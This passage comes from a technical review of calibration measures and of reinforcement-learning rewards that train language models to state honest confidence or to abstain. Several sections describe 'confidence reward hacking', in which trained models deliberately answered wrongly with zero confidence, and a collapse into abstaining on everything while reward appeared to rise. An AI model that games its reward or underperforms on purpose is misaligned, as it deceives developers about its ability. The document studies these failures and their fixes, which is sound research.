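The honest forecaster says 50% only on Monday, and it rains, so a third of the forecasts have a calibration gap of 0.5. The other forecaster says 50% again on Tuesday, knowing that it will be dry, so it rains on exactly half of the 50% days. If Monday had been dry, saying 50% on Wednesday, when rain was certain, would have had the same effect. Over a hundred such three-day runs, the honest forecaster's expected calibration error is about 1.3 points, while the other's is always zero despite misleading the public one day in three. Under the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, the dishonest forecaster's loss is twice the honest one's.

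The problem also arises when outcomes are uncertain. Haghtalab and colleagues also study the smooth calibration error, which replaces bins with weights that change gradually with the stated probability. If outcomes are independent and none is nearly certain, an honest forecaster's total error grows like the square root of the number of forecasts, while a strategic forecaster's can grow far more slowly.

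### Measures that do not reward misreporting

Haghtalab and colleagues want a calibration measure to have three properties. It is truthful if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities gets the lowest expected error by reporting them. It is complete if the average error of accurate forecasts shrinks towards zero as the record grows, and sound if the error stays large for forecasts that are systematically off. Expected calibration error is complete and sound but not truthful. The Brier score is truthful and sound but not complete, because someone who correctly forecasts 50% for a fair coin gets an error of 0.25 on every toss, so the average never shrinks.

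Their own measure selects each day with a probability of one half, computes the smooth calibration error on the selected days, and averages over all possible selections. Offsetting Monday's miss on Tuesday now helps only in selections that include both days, and it adds an error in those that include Tuesday but not Monday. In the three-day example these effects cancel, so the expected total error is 0.25 with or without the trick. Their main theorem is that, however long the record, an honest forecaster's expected error is at most a constant multiple of the lowest achievable one, so some gain from dishonest forecasts is still possible.

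Hartline and colleagues' averaged two-bin error completely removes the incentive to misreport, but only for a batch of independent events where the forecaster submits every forecast before seeing any outcome.

1. Choose a cut-off at random between 0 and 1, and put the forecasts below it in one bin and the rest in another.
2. In each bin, subtract the number of events that happened from the sum of the forecasts, and square the result.
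3. Add the two squares and divide by the square of the total number of forecasts.
4. Average over all cut-offs.

Ordinary binned error divides by the size of each bin, so a forecaster can lower it by pooling forecasts. Without that division, an honest forecaster's expected squared error in a bin is the variance of the number of events in that bin that occur. Variances of independent events add up, so the total for the two bins is the sum of p(1 − p) over all the events, where p is each event's probability, wherever the cut-off falls. A false report can move forecasts between bins without changing this sum, and any bias it creates adds the square of that bias to the expected squared error. Hartline and colleagues show that an evaluator who prefers more bins can get the same protection by squaring the errors and putting equal numbers of forecasts in each bin.

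However, the reward for being informative is tiny. If the 1,000 flights are a random sample from a population with evenly spread chances of delay, the expected error is 0.00017 for the honest forecaster and 0.00025 for someone who always says 50%. Luck can easily outweigh a difference that small, and both figures shrink towards zero as the record grows. Any complete measure has this weakness, because a forecaster who always states the base rate is calibrated. A certificate should therefore also report something like the Brier score.

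The protection also disappears if the forecaster sees earlier outcomes before making later forecasts. In the three-day example, saying 50% on Tuesday reduces the two-bin error to zero. The argument relies on independence to add up the variances, so that step fails if a storm delays every flight at one airport.

Lu and colleagues extend the method to questions with several possible answers, where the forecaster names one and states its confidence in it. An honest confidence of q contributes q(1 − q) to the expected error, which is 0.25 for an answer with a 50% chance and 0.09 for one with a 10% chance. A forecaster could therefore lower its expected error by naming a less likely answer. Adding a penalty for each wrong answer changes the contribution to q(1 − q) + (1 − q) = 1 − q², which is lowest for the most likely answer. In the classifier experiment, the corrected measure gave much steadier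 trends when the number of bins changed, although all the classifiers shared one architecture and one set of test images.

Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) prove in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that no complete and sound calibration measure for sequential forecasts can be exactly truthful, even when outcomes are independent. Their simplest example has ten days with a 50% chance of rain, followed by ten days when rain is certain. There is a 1 in 1,024 chance that the first ten days are all dry. If that happens, a forecaster who said 50% on each of them looks badly wrong, but can look perfectly calibrated by also saying 50% on the ten wet days. This example assumes that the order of the days doesn't affect the measure, but the general proof does not.

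Such opportunities can be very rare, and Gokul and colleagues construct measures under which honesty is almost exactly optimal over long records. They subtract an allowance for bad luck from the smooth calibration error, count anything below zero as zero, and add a small multiple of the Brier score. An honest forecaster nearly always falls within the allowance and so has almost nothing to gain by offsetting misses. But the allowance also hides real errors. One setting permitted by their theorem gives an allowance of 0.1 for 10,000 forecasts, so an airline that understated every risk of delay by nine percentage points would usually receive only the small Brier penalty.

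### Guarantees for particular decisions

Alice, who uses the forecasts, cares about calibration error only if it leads her to a bad decision. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) defines decision calibration for a stated set of users. Each user's average loss must equal the loss they would calculate from the forecasts, and no user can do better on average by switching to another user's decision rule.

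Calibrated confidence in the most likely answer gives this guarantee to users who choose between that answer and "I don't know", including when error penalties create that choice, whatever fixed loss they assign to abstaining. A hospital deciding whether to treat a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions needs more than this confidence, because the harm of leaving the lesion untreated depends on the condition.

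Calibrating every combination of seven probabilities would protect all users, but the data required grow exponentially with the number of conditions. Zhao and colleagues keep the data requirement manageable by limiting the number of actions a user can choose between. Their algorithm repeatedly finds the decision rule whose loss is estimated least accurately from the forecasts, then corrects the forecasts for that rule. In their skin-lesion example, the hospital's true loss was generally much greater than the forecasts implied before correction, but the two almost matched afterwards. In a wider test with three actions and 500 randomly generated sets of costs, about five corrections were enough, and the classifier's accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points. The benefit was smaller with 1,000 image categories. Zhao and colleagues' software uses an approximate search because, as *On Computationally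 Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows, decision calibration can take impractical amounts of computation even with two actions.

*Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration* (Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) defines threshold calibration, a standard for forecasts of a quantity, such as how many days a patient will stay in hospital. It protects users who choose between two actions according to whether the quantity is likely to fall below a cut-off. The usual test for such forecasts checks that, across all patients, 10% of outcomes fall below the forecasts' 10% mark, 20% below the 20% mark, and so on. A forecaster can pass this test while giving half of the patients an 80% chance of leaving within three days and the other half a 20% chance, when the real figures are 60% and 40%. A hospital that books a new patient into each of the first group's beds after three days would expect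 20% of those beds to still be occupied, but would find 40% occupied.

Threshold calibration requires the forecasts to pass the test separately for the patients on each side of any such dividing line. Sahoo and colleagues prove that forecasts meet this condition if and only if every user of this kind can predict their average loss correctly. In their simulation of 2,500 users with different cut-offs and costs, their method reduced errors in predicted loss more than the alternatives did. But a forecaster who gives every patient the same overall distribution also passes, so the loss that the hospital correctly predicts may still be large.

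Hu and Wu cover every user whose payoff lies between 0 and 1. Their calibration decision loss is the most that any such user loses on average by trusting the stated forecasts instead of replacing each with the frequency observed when it was given. They prove that this loss lies between the square of the expected calibration error and twice that error. If an airline's calibration error is 0.05, a passenger with $100 at stake on each decision loses at most $10 per decision on average from the miscalibration. The loss compares the airline's forecasts only with a corrected version of themselves, so an airline that always states the base rate also scores perfectly.

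Guarantees of this kind can conflict with honesty. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, study sequential forecasts and measures that cap every user's regret, which is how much better the user would have done with the best constant forecast. If such a measure is also complete, an honest forecaster's total error can grow in proportion to the number of forecasts, while a strategic forecaster's grows only like the square root of that number. This happens because a tiny change in a forecast can flip a user's decision. The conflict mostly disappears if the true probabilities vary slightly at random, and Qiao and Zhao offer a measure that is truthful up to a modest factor in that case.

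### What a good record leaves out

Jessica Hullman objects that a forecaster can achieve calibration through "clever posthoc error accounting" without helping anyone make a good individual decision. Hu and Wu describe a classic 1998 result that supports her objection. A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can achieve low calibration error against any sequence of outcomes by choosing forecasts partly at random, based on their record so far. Asking for all the forecasts in advance prevents this, but a forecaster can still achieve calibration by stating the base rate every time.

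Her other objection, that calibration is enough only for people with no information beyond the forecast, also applies to decision calibration. Zhao and colleagues consider only users who act on the forecast alone, which excludes a doctor who has examined the patient. Doctors may also have to defend a particular decision in court, where a good average is little help.

Multicalibration partly solves this problem by requiring forecasts to be calibrated within many overlapping groups at once. An airline calibrated separately for each airport would have told Alice 40% instead of 30%. But this works only for information that the forecaster has recorded, and Hullman doubts in a follow-up post that fields such as medicine have enough data. She cites medical researchers who regard calibration for every combination of patient characteristics as utopian and consider ordinary calibration sufficient to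 avoid harmful decisions. However, ordinary calibration doesn't guarantee this if the doctor has relevant information that the model lacks.

### When an average guarantee is enough

An average guarantee suits someone who makes many similar decisions, bears their combined result and knows nothing useful beyond the forecast. One example is an airline deciding how many spare crews to keep. If each of 1,000 flights has a calibrated 30% forecast of delay and the delays are independent, about 270 to 330 flights will usually be late. The airline can plan for that many delays without knowing which flights they will affect. Alice learns much less from the same record because she takes only one flight.

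The record must also cover the cases the user will face. A company whose staff all fly from San Francisco needs the airline's record for flights from San Francisco, and last year's figures will mislead the company if the schedule has since changed.

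## Training a model to state honest confidence

If a language model overstates its confidence, developers can retrain it using a score for its stated probabilities as the reward. The usual reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, compares the reward for each response with the average for the model's responses to the same question, and makes a response more likely only if its reward is above average.

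One round of training has four steps.

1. The model reasons about a question, gives an answer and states a confidence q.
2. A checker compares the answer with an answer key and marks it right or wrong.
3. A formula turns the mark and q into a reward.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model towards the responses with the highest rewards.

Ordinary training of reasoning models gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the model's confidence, so it rewards guessing. If the reward also scores the model's stated confidence, the model learns to state how likely the checker is to accept its answer, which may differ from how likely the answer is to be right. If the checker rejects one in ten right answers, a model that is certain its answer is right scores best by stating 90% confidence.

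### Why a proper score is not enough

A proper score rewards honesty about a given answer, but in training the model also chooses the answer. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right and says so. Under the Brier reward, which is −(1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence, its expected reward is 0.6 × (−0.16) + 0.4 × (−0.36) = −0.24. If it instead writes nonsense and states 0% confidence, it gets 0, the highest possible reward. Tan and colleagues use the term "confidence reward hacking" for deliberately giving a wrong answer with low stated confidence to get a higher reward.

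Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, solve the problem by adding 1 point for a right answer. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), gives 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong. An honest attempt now expects

p − p(1 − p) = p²,

which is 0.36 at 60%, while nonsense still earns 0. Because p² rises with p, the model always does best to give the answer most likely to be right. This is also the reward that came from adding up answer-or-abstain decisions over every threshold.

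The same fix fails for the logarithmic score. With 1 point added for a right answer, the expected score of an honest attempt is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). This is −0.07 at 60% and negative whenever p is below about 65%. A bigger bonus lowers this threshold but never removes it, because near p = 0 the expected logarithmic loss rises more steeply with p than the expected value of any fixed bonus. Damani and colleagues prove that a large enough bonus works for any proper score with bounded losses.

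### Conditions for a reward that cannot be hacked

Tan and colleagues extend the result to bonuses that vary with stated confidence q. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer and g(q) the reward for a wrong one, both smooth. They call the pair non-hackable if reporting honest confidence always maximizes the expected reward and a better chance of being right never lowers it. They prove that a pair is non-hackable exactly when three conditions hold.

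1. For a tiny increase in q, the gain if right and the loss if wrong are in the ratio (1 − q) to q, which is the condition for a proper score.
2. As q rises, f never falls and g never rises.
3. At the lowest confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The proof is based on how the expected reward for an honest attempt, p × f(p) + (1 − p) × g(p), changes as p increases. The first condition makes the changes in f and g cancel out, so the slope is f(p) − g(p), the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers. The second condition ensures that this gap never shrinks as p increases. If the gap is not negative at zero confidence, it is never negative, so trying harder never reduces the expected reward.

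In RLCR, correct and wrong answers earn the same reward when stated with zero confidence, so 1 point is the smallest correctness bonus that works with the Brier score. If the Brier part is doubled without raising the bonus, a correct answer at zero confidence earns less than a wrong one. A deliberate error then earns more on average than an honest attempt whenever p, the chance that the attempt is correct, is below 50%. The table gives the expected reward for an honest attempt under the main schemes that Tan and colleagues tested. A deliberate error with 0% confidence earns 0 under all of them.

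| Reward | If right | If wrong | Honest attempt, p = 0.3 | Honest attempt, p = 0.6 | When deliberate errors pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | Never |
| Brier alone | −(1 − q)² | −q² | −0.21 | −0.24 | Unless certain |
| Logarithmic alone | ln q | ln(1 − q) | −0.61 | −0.67 | Unless certain |
| Logarithmic + 1 | 1 + ln q | ln(1 − q) | −0.31 | −0.07 | p below about 65% |
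| Double Brier + 1 | 1 − 2(1 − q)² | −2q² | −0.12 | 0.12 | p below 50% |
| RLCR | 1 − (1 − q)² | −q² | 0.09 | 0.36 | Never |
| Brier-log hybrid | q | q + ln(1 − q) | 0.05 | 0.23 | Never |

A reward for correctness alone passes the test because it ignores q, so an honest report is exactly as good as any other. If f and g change at every level of confidence, as in RLCR and the hybrid, the honest report is better than any other.

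A developer can still choose whether to penalize overconfidence or underconfidence more. Tan and colleagues arrange the non-hackable schemes in a range, from correctness only at the overconfident end, through RLCR in the middle, to the hybrid at the underconfident end. Two adjustable families of schemes fill the gaps. Schemes on the overconfident side put more weight on low thresholds, so they penalize overstating a belief less than understating it by the same amount. Under one of them, Overconfidence-4, a model that believes 70% loses 0.0049 points on average by stating 80% and 0.0056 by stating 60%. Stating its true belief is still a model's best strategy throughout the range. The difference in penalties matters when a model can't estimate its chances exactly and will overstate or understate them.

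### Where deliberate errors appeared

Tan and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on two collections of maths problems and two versions of HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document. They modified one version by removing two documents at random, so the model sometimes lacked the information it needed. These are its accuracy rates after training, in percent.

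| Reward | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath, hard | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 41.9 | 32.3 |
| Brier alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Logarithmic + 1 | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 27.5 |
| Double Brier + 1 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 31.9 |
| RLCR | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 39.8 | 31.2 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 61.1 | 40.0 | 19.2 | 29.2 | 31.7 |

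With the Brier score alone, the model stopped giving right answers. Doubling the Brier part reduced its right answers by about a sixth on the easy HotpotQA questions and by more than half on the hard ones. The theory predicts this pattern, because deliberate errors raise the expected reward only where the model is likely to fail. Some of its responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Tan and colleagues warn that a developer could miss this selective hacking if overall accuracy rose during training.

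The theory is less good at predicting where hacking will occur. On DeepMath, both hackable rewards with a bonus reduced accuracy to almost zero, even on easy questions that the model could otherwise get right 53% of the time. They did little damage on hard BigMath questions, which the model got right less often. Tan and colleagues did not determine why. They also found no sign of hacking with a logarithmic reward scaled down so far that deliberate errors increase the expected reward only when p is below about 1.3%.

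Non-hackable schemes can also reduce accuracy. On DeepMath, the hybrid reduced accuracy on hard questions from 41.9% to 29.2%, although it never rewards a deliberate error. This is possibly because it gives very little reward for improving where the model is weak. Raising the chance of a right answer from 0% to 10% adds 0.1 points when only correctness is rewarded, 0.01 under RLCR and 0.005 under the hybrid.

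In a game that Damani and colleagues designed to provoke reward hacking, a model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw, or it could answer −1 with 0% confidence. When trained with the logarithmic score plus 1, it chose −1 nearly every time, so it got no answers right and had a calibration error of zero. When trained with RLCR, it was right 34.4% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.02. But when they used the logarithmic reward to train a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, they saw no hacking, only slightly lower accuracy than with RLCR (59.5% against 62.1%). They suspect that both the data and the size of the model matter. A developer who sees no problem with a hackable reward on one model therefore can't assume that it will be safe with another.

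### What RLCR achieved

For their main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on either 20,000 HotpotQA questions or 15,000 maths problems. A third of the HotpotQA questions came with both relevant paragraphs, a third with one and a third with neither. The model had to write an analysis of what might be wrong with its answer before stating its confidence. The researchers then tested it on similar questions and on other subjects, including trivia, science and common sense.

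| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error | Accuracy, other subjects | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (HotpotQA tests) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary, on HotpotQA | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR, on HotpotQA | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| None (maths tests) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Ordinary, on maths | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
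| RLCR, on maths | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

RLCR lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point on questions similar to the training questions and greatly improved calibration. On other subjects, ordinary training made calibration worse than before any training, while RLCR roughly halved the calibration error, to 0.21. That is still a large error for a user deciding whether to trust an answer. When asked the same question repeatedly on those subjects, the model also often gave high confidence to several contradictory answers, so its confidence in them added up to more than 100%.

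Calibration error doesn't show whether a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers measure this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means the confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. On HotpotQA, AUROC was 0.50 after ordinary training and 0.69 after RLCR.

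The reward contributed more to calibration than the written analysis did. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its doubts reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its error from 0.03 to 0.09 and cut the length of its responses by more than half. A developer who needs short responses can skip the analysis and keep most of the improvement in calibration.

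A serious alternative is to have a separate model judge the answers. Damani and colleagues trained one model in the ordinary way, then trained a second 7-billion-parameter model to predict whether each answer was right. On maths, the second model matched RLCR's calibration error of 0.10 and had a better AUROC, 0.78 against 0.67. It did worse than RLCR on other subjects, and this approach requires running two large models.

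In the maths experiment, they also tried showing the model 500 examples of good analysis before RLCR. Calibration improved, but accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning but then gave an apparently random number as its final answer, presumably because its training problems all had numerical answers. Adding a sentence to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

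RLCR's gains also vary between models. With the newer Qwen3-8B, it reduced calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.36 to 0.23, while again maintaining accuracy.

### Training only the confidence

A developer can rule out deliberate errors by training only the model's stated confidence, not its answers. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) has the model answer first, treats that answer as fixed, and rewards only the confidence the model then states on a scale from 0 to 10. The method can safely use the logarithmic score, with the loss capped when the stated confidence is 0 or 10, because the model can't raise its reward by changing the answer.

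Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, cut its calibration error from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. The model was then given two unfamiliar tests. Its calibration error fell from 0.448 to 0.115 on medical exam questions. On common-sense questions the error was 0.293, no better than before training, though AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64. A small program trained to estimate confidence from the model's internal activity had a slightly lower error on trivia, 0.019, but a much higher one on common-sense questions, 0.482.

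This approach is safe, but it doesn't improve the model's answers. A developer who wants better reasoning has to train for it separately, and Damani and colleagues found that training for reasoning first and confidence second can work less well. They took a model that had finished ordinary training on HotpotQA and rewarded only its analysis and confidence, using the Brier score. Accuracy held at 62.0%, and the calibration error of 0.08 was respectable, but AUROC was only 0.53. The model had learned roughly how often it was right, but not which answers were right. When they applied the same reward to the whole response, including the answer, accuracy fell to zero.

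### Adding confidence in the reasoning

RLCR rewards a model for being confident in a right answer even if its reasoning was faulty. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, propose that the model state its confidence that its reasoning is sound, r, alongside its confidence in its answer, q. They subtract from the RLCR reward a multiple of (q − r)² if the answer is right, or a multiple of r² if it is wrong. High confidence in a right answer then earns the full reward only if the model also states high confidence in its reasoning, which nobody checks during training.

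They trained three models on maths problems and tested them on maths of varying difficulty.

| Model | Accuracy: ordinary | RLCR | RL-ARC | Calibration error: ordinary | RLCR | RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 56.5% | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 66.1% | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Llama-8B | 59.5% | 52.1% | 56.7% | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

RLCR loses more accuracy here than in Damani and colleagues' experiments, especially with the Llama model. Part of the difference may be because Lee and Lee included problems from difficult mathematics competitions, where a model that is usually wrong gains little under RLCR from being right slightly more often. RL-ARC recovered some or most of the lost accuracy. On other subjects, the three models' calibration errors were 0.16, 0.17 and 0.19 with RL-ARC, compared with 0.20, 0.22 and 0.28 with RLCR.

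However, the reward is no longer proper. Suppose both added penalties have a weight of 0.5 and the model's actual confidence in its answer is 70%. It maximises its expected reward by stating about 63% confidence in the answer (q) and 44% in the reasoning (r), because lowering q reduces the penalty for keeping r low in case the answer is wrong. Some of the improvement in calibration may therefore come from a general push towards lower confidence, which helps an already overconfident model. The results for Qwen2.5-7B fit this explanation, since AUROC rose only from 0.58 to 0.60 on maths and did not change on other subjects. With Qwen3-8B, AUROC on maths rose from 0.76 to 0.83, so that model's confidence also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

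### Larger models and unfamiliar questions

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) tested RLCR on a 30-billion-parameter model, several times larger than those in the other experiments. On maths problems like those in its training, the model had a calibration error of 0.029 after RLCR and 0.162 after ordinary training, with accuracy of 82.6% and 83.3% respectively. These figures may slightly overstate performance, because the researchers used the same test problems to choose which saved version of each model to report.

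The larger model's calibration on maths did not carry over to SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, where it got 4.9% right and had a calibration error of 0.437. If it was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was about 49%. Ordinary training was far worse, with an error of 0.942, but a user who relied on the RLCR model's confidence would still have been badly misled. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, ordinary training raised accuracy from 54.0% to 59.9%, while RLCR lowered it to 42.8%, a loss that could not be predicted from the model's calibration on maths.

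CALIBER trains a model to state its confidence twice. Before reasoning, the model estimates how likely it is to solve the problem, and the reward depends on how close this estimate is to the share of its attempts at that problem that succeed. After answering, it states its confidence in that answer, and the reward depends on how closely this matches the result, right or wrong. In tests by CALIBER's developers, the 30-billion-parameter model trained this way had a calibration error of 0.025 on GPQA, against 0.130 with RLCR, and an accuracy of 58.0%. So training for calibration need not reduce accuracy on hard science questions. On SimpleQA, though, the calibration error with CALIBER was still 0.399.

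Finlay and colleagues trained the large model to state its confidence only before reasoning. Its error on maths was 0.023, almost the lowest of any method, but its AUROC was 0.508 because it stated nearly the same confidence for every problem.

### Why confidence bunches at a few values

Models often start training already stating only a few high confidence values. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, gave three recent open models maths questions and found that fewer than 5% of their responses stated confidence below 50%, even when many answers were wrong. They then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with RLCR. Its calibration error fell, but its AUROC did not rise, because the model mostly shifted between a few common values, bringing its average confidence closer to its average accuracy.

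A reward can be proper and still fail to teach honesty if the model almost never states the honest number. In reinforcement learning, a model learns only from responses it tries, and the push towards a particular number is proportional to how often the model already states it. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right but says 95% in 98 cases out of 100 and 60% in the other two. The honest number earns a better reward on average, but the push towards it is only about a thirteenth as strong as it would be if the model said each number half the time.

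Between an easier and a harder set of maths problems, the RLCR model's accuracy fell by 39.1%, but its average confidence fell by only 9.7%. Developers can check for this problem by counting how many different confidence levels a model states and by comparing its average confidence on easy and hard questions.

Wang and colleagues correct the habit before reinforcement learning begins. They have the model attempt each training question 50 times and give each attempt a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the result of that attempt. If 20 of the 50 attempts are right, the target is 70% for each right answer and 20% for each wrong one, and these targets average to the true rate of 40%. They then train the model to imitate these attempts and their target confidences, using equal numbers of examples for each target value so that it practises using the whole scale.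 The model learns reasoning only from the correct attempts, but learns stated confidence from all of them.

Starting RLCR from this point reduced Qwen3-8B's calibration error from 0.145 to 0.086 on maths and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects, with slightly higher accuracy on both. The same starting point also improved calibration under four other rewards, including the one from *Rewarding Doubt*. The remaining error on other subjects still matters for anyone who sets a confidence threshold, because a model that is really 60% sure but states 78% will answer a question that requires at least 75% confidence.

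## Training a model to abstain, or filtering its answers

A stated confidence protects a user only if the model or a filter withholds answers whose confidence is below the threshold t. A developer can train the model to abstain by rewarding it for choosing well between answering and saying "I don't know", or leave the model unchanged and release an answer only when a separate estimate of the answer's chance of being right exceeds t.

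### Three-way rewards

Developers directly train a model to choose between answering and abstaining by using the same scores as an exam with penalties: 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly in some attempts and says "I don't know" in the others. Ordinary training gives all these attempts the same score, so the model learns nothing from them. With the three-way reward, the abstentions score above average and become more likely. If the other attempts are right instead, the abstentions score below average and become less likely.

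In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 this way with L = 1, using factual questions from CRAG and giving the model web pages to consult. They also tried giving half a point for abstaining, which raises the threshold to 75%, and deducting half a point for it, which lowers the threshold to 25%.

| Training | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate among answers |
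|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 47% |
| Right or not right | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
| Abstaining earns −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 32% |
| Abstaining earns 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 26% |
| Abstaining earns 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 24% |

Compared with ordinary training, the standard three-way reward halved the number of wrong answers and lowered accuracy by 3.7 percentage points. The result depended on a good checker, because one that rejects right answers makes answering look riskier than it is. Wei and colleagues normally used another language model to judge the answers. When they used a simple rule-based checker instead, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and got almost none right.

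Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained a separate model for each value of L, the penalty for a wrong answer. On hard competition maths, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with L = 0 answered nearly everything and got 11.4% wrong. The model trained with L = 1 answered about 94% of the problems, and 6.25% of its responses, counting abstentions, were wrong. The model trained with L = 10, which implies a confidence threshold of 91%, answered 66%, and 2.75% of its responses were wrong, or about 4% of the answers it gave.

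In the same study, a smaller model trained on logic puzzles with L = 1 abstained on 19.5% of them. When Mohamadi and colleagues asked again after each abstention, up to 64 times, the share of puzzles it answered correctly rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. Many of the abstentions therefore came from one failed line of reasoning on a puzzle the model could solve.

### When the penalty has no effect

Separate models are inconvenient if users need different thresholds, so developers have tried training a single model on prompts that state varying thresholds. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did this with Qwen3-4B, setting L to t/(1 − t) for each question. The model's abstention rate barely changed with t, and it abstained too often even at t = 0. Mohamadi and colleagues' single model abstained more as the stated penalty rose,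 but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained models.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to how the GRPO training algorithm scales rewards. After subtracting the average reward for a question, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Suppose four of eight attempts are wrong and four are abstentions. The rewards are half a point above or below the average with L = 1, and 4.5 points with L = 9. Dividing by the standard deviation turns both into +1 and −1, so the model gets the same push toward abstaining at a 50% threshold as at a 90% one.

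The size of the penalty affects training only when the model's attempts at a question include a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. He et al. found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training. The size may still have some effect, since the three versions of TruthRL abstained at different rates.

He and colleagues stopped dividing by the standard deviation. Without that division, a few errors at a 99% threshold, each penalized 99 points, can outweigh everything else. They multiplied all three rewards by (1 − t)ᵇ, which doesn't affect the best choice, and gradually raised b from 0 to 1 during training. At a 90% threshold, the rewards for right and wrong answers start at 1 and −9 and shrink to 0.1 and −0.9.

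With this method, raising the stated threshold from 10% to 90% increased a 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight tests. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still about nine points below the 90% the user asked for. On obscure factual questions, it missed its targets by almost as much as a model with ordinary training.

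### Collapse into one answer for everything

Rewarding abstention has no effect if a model never outputs "I don't know" during training, and a model that stops answering can't learn which answers would have been right.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Abstention as an Action* how a model can learn to abstain on every question. This can start when the model's overall accuracy is below the threshold, so that answering every question would lose points on average. Training then pushes the model towards abstaining. Because it uses the same internal signals to decide whether to answer each question, the push from the hard questions also makes it answer fewer easy ones. With a separate setting for each question, it would abstain only on the hard ones.

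Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the original model, which should pull the model back. Che and colleagues show that the push from the reward and the pull from this penalty are both multiplied by P(1 − P), where P is the model's probability of answering. That factor is 0.25 when P is 50%, about 0.01 when P is 1% and 0.0001 when P is one in ten thousand. Both therefore fade as P approaches zero, and the model stays near total abstention. Its average reward climbs from a negative number towards zero, so the training curve seems to show steady improvement.

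Che and colleagues produced the collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They tracked 500 questions the model could answer reliably, mixed with others it usually got wrong. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering the 500 fell from almost 100% to below 1%. When they forced it to answer, it was still right at least 94% of the time. In a control run without the reward signal from the difficult questions, the median did not fall. A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps and started answering again only after more than 6,000 steps. The researchers built the mixture to trigger the collapse. They also made the model choose between answering and abstaining with its first word, so free-form refusals may behave differently.

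Low accuracy does not always lead to collapse. In the TruthRL experiments, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model without web pages to consult initially got more CRAG questions wrong than right, but it still answered a third of them after training. A high penalty makes collapse more likely. Mohamadi and colleagues' model ended up abstaining on all the logic puzzles with L = 20. With L = 10, it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles after 80 steps, but on only about 10% by step 300.

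Researchers have tried several remedies.

- Some algorithms discard groups of attempts that all earned the same reward and sample new ones. Che and colleagues prove that this does not prevent the collapse, because the extra sampling cancels out the faster progress per step.
- Dividing by the standard deviation creates a different error once answers are rare. If one attempt in eight is an answer, it gets a push of +2.65 if right and −2.65 if wrong, whatever the penalty. The model then learns to answer above 50% confidence, even if L = 9 was meant to set the threshold at 90%. Leaving out the division avoids this, but the model can still collapse.
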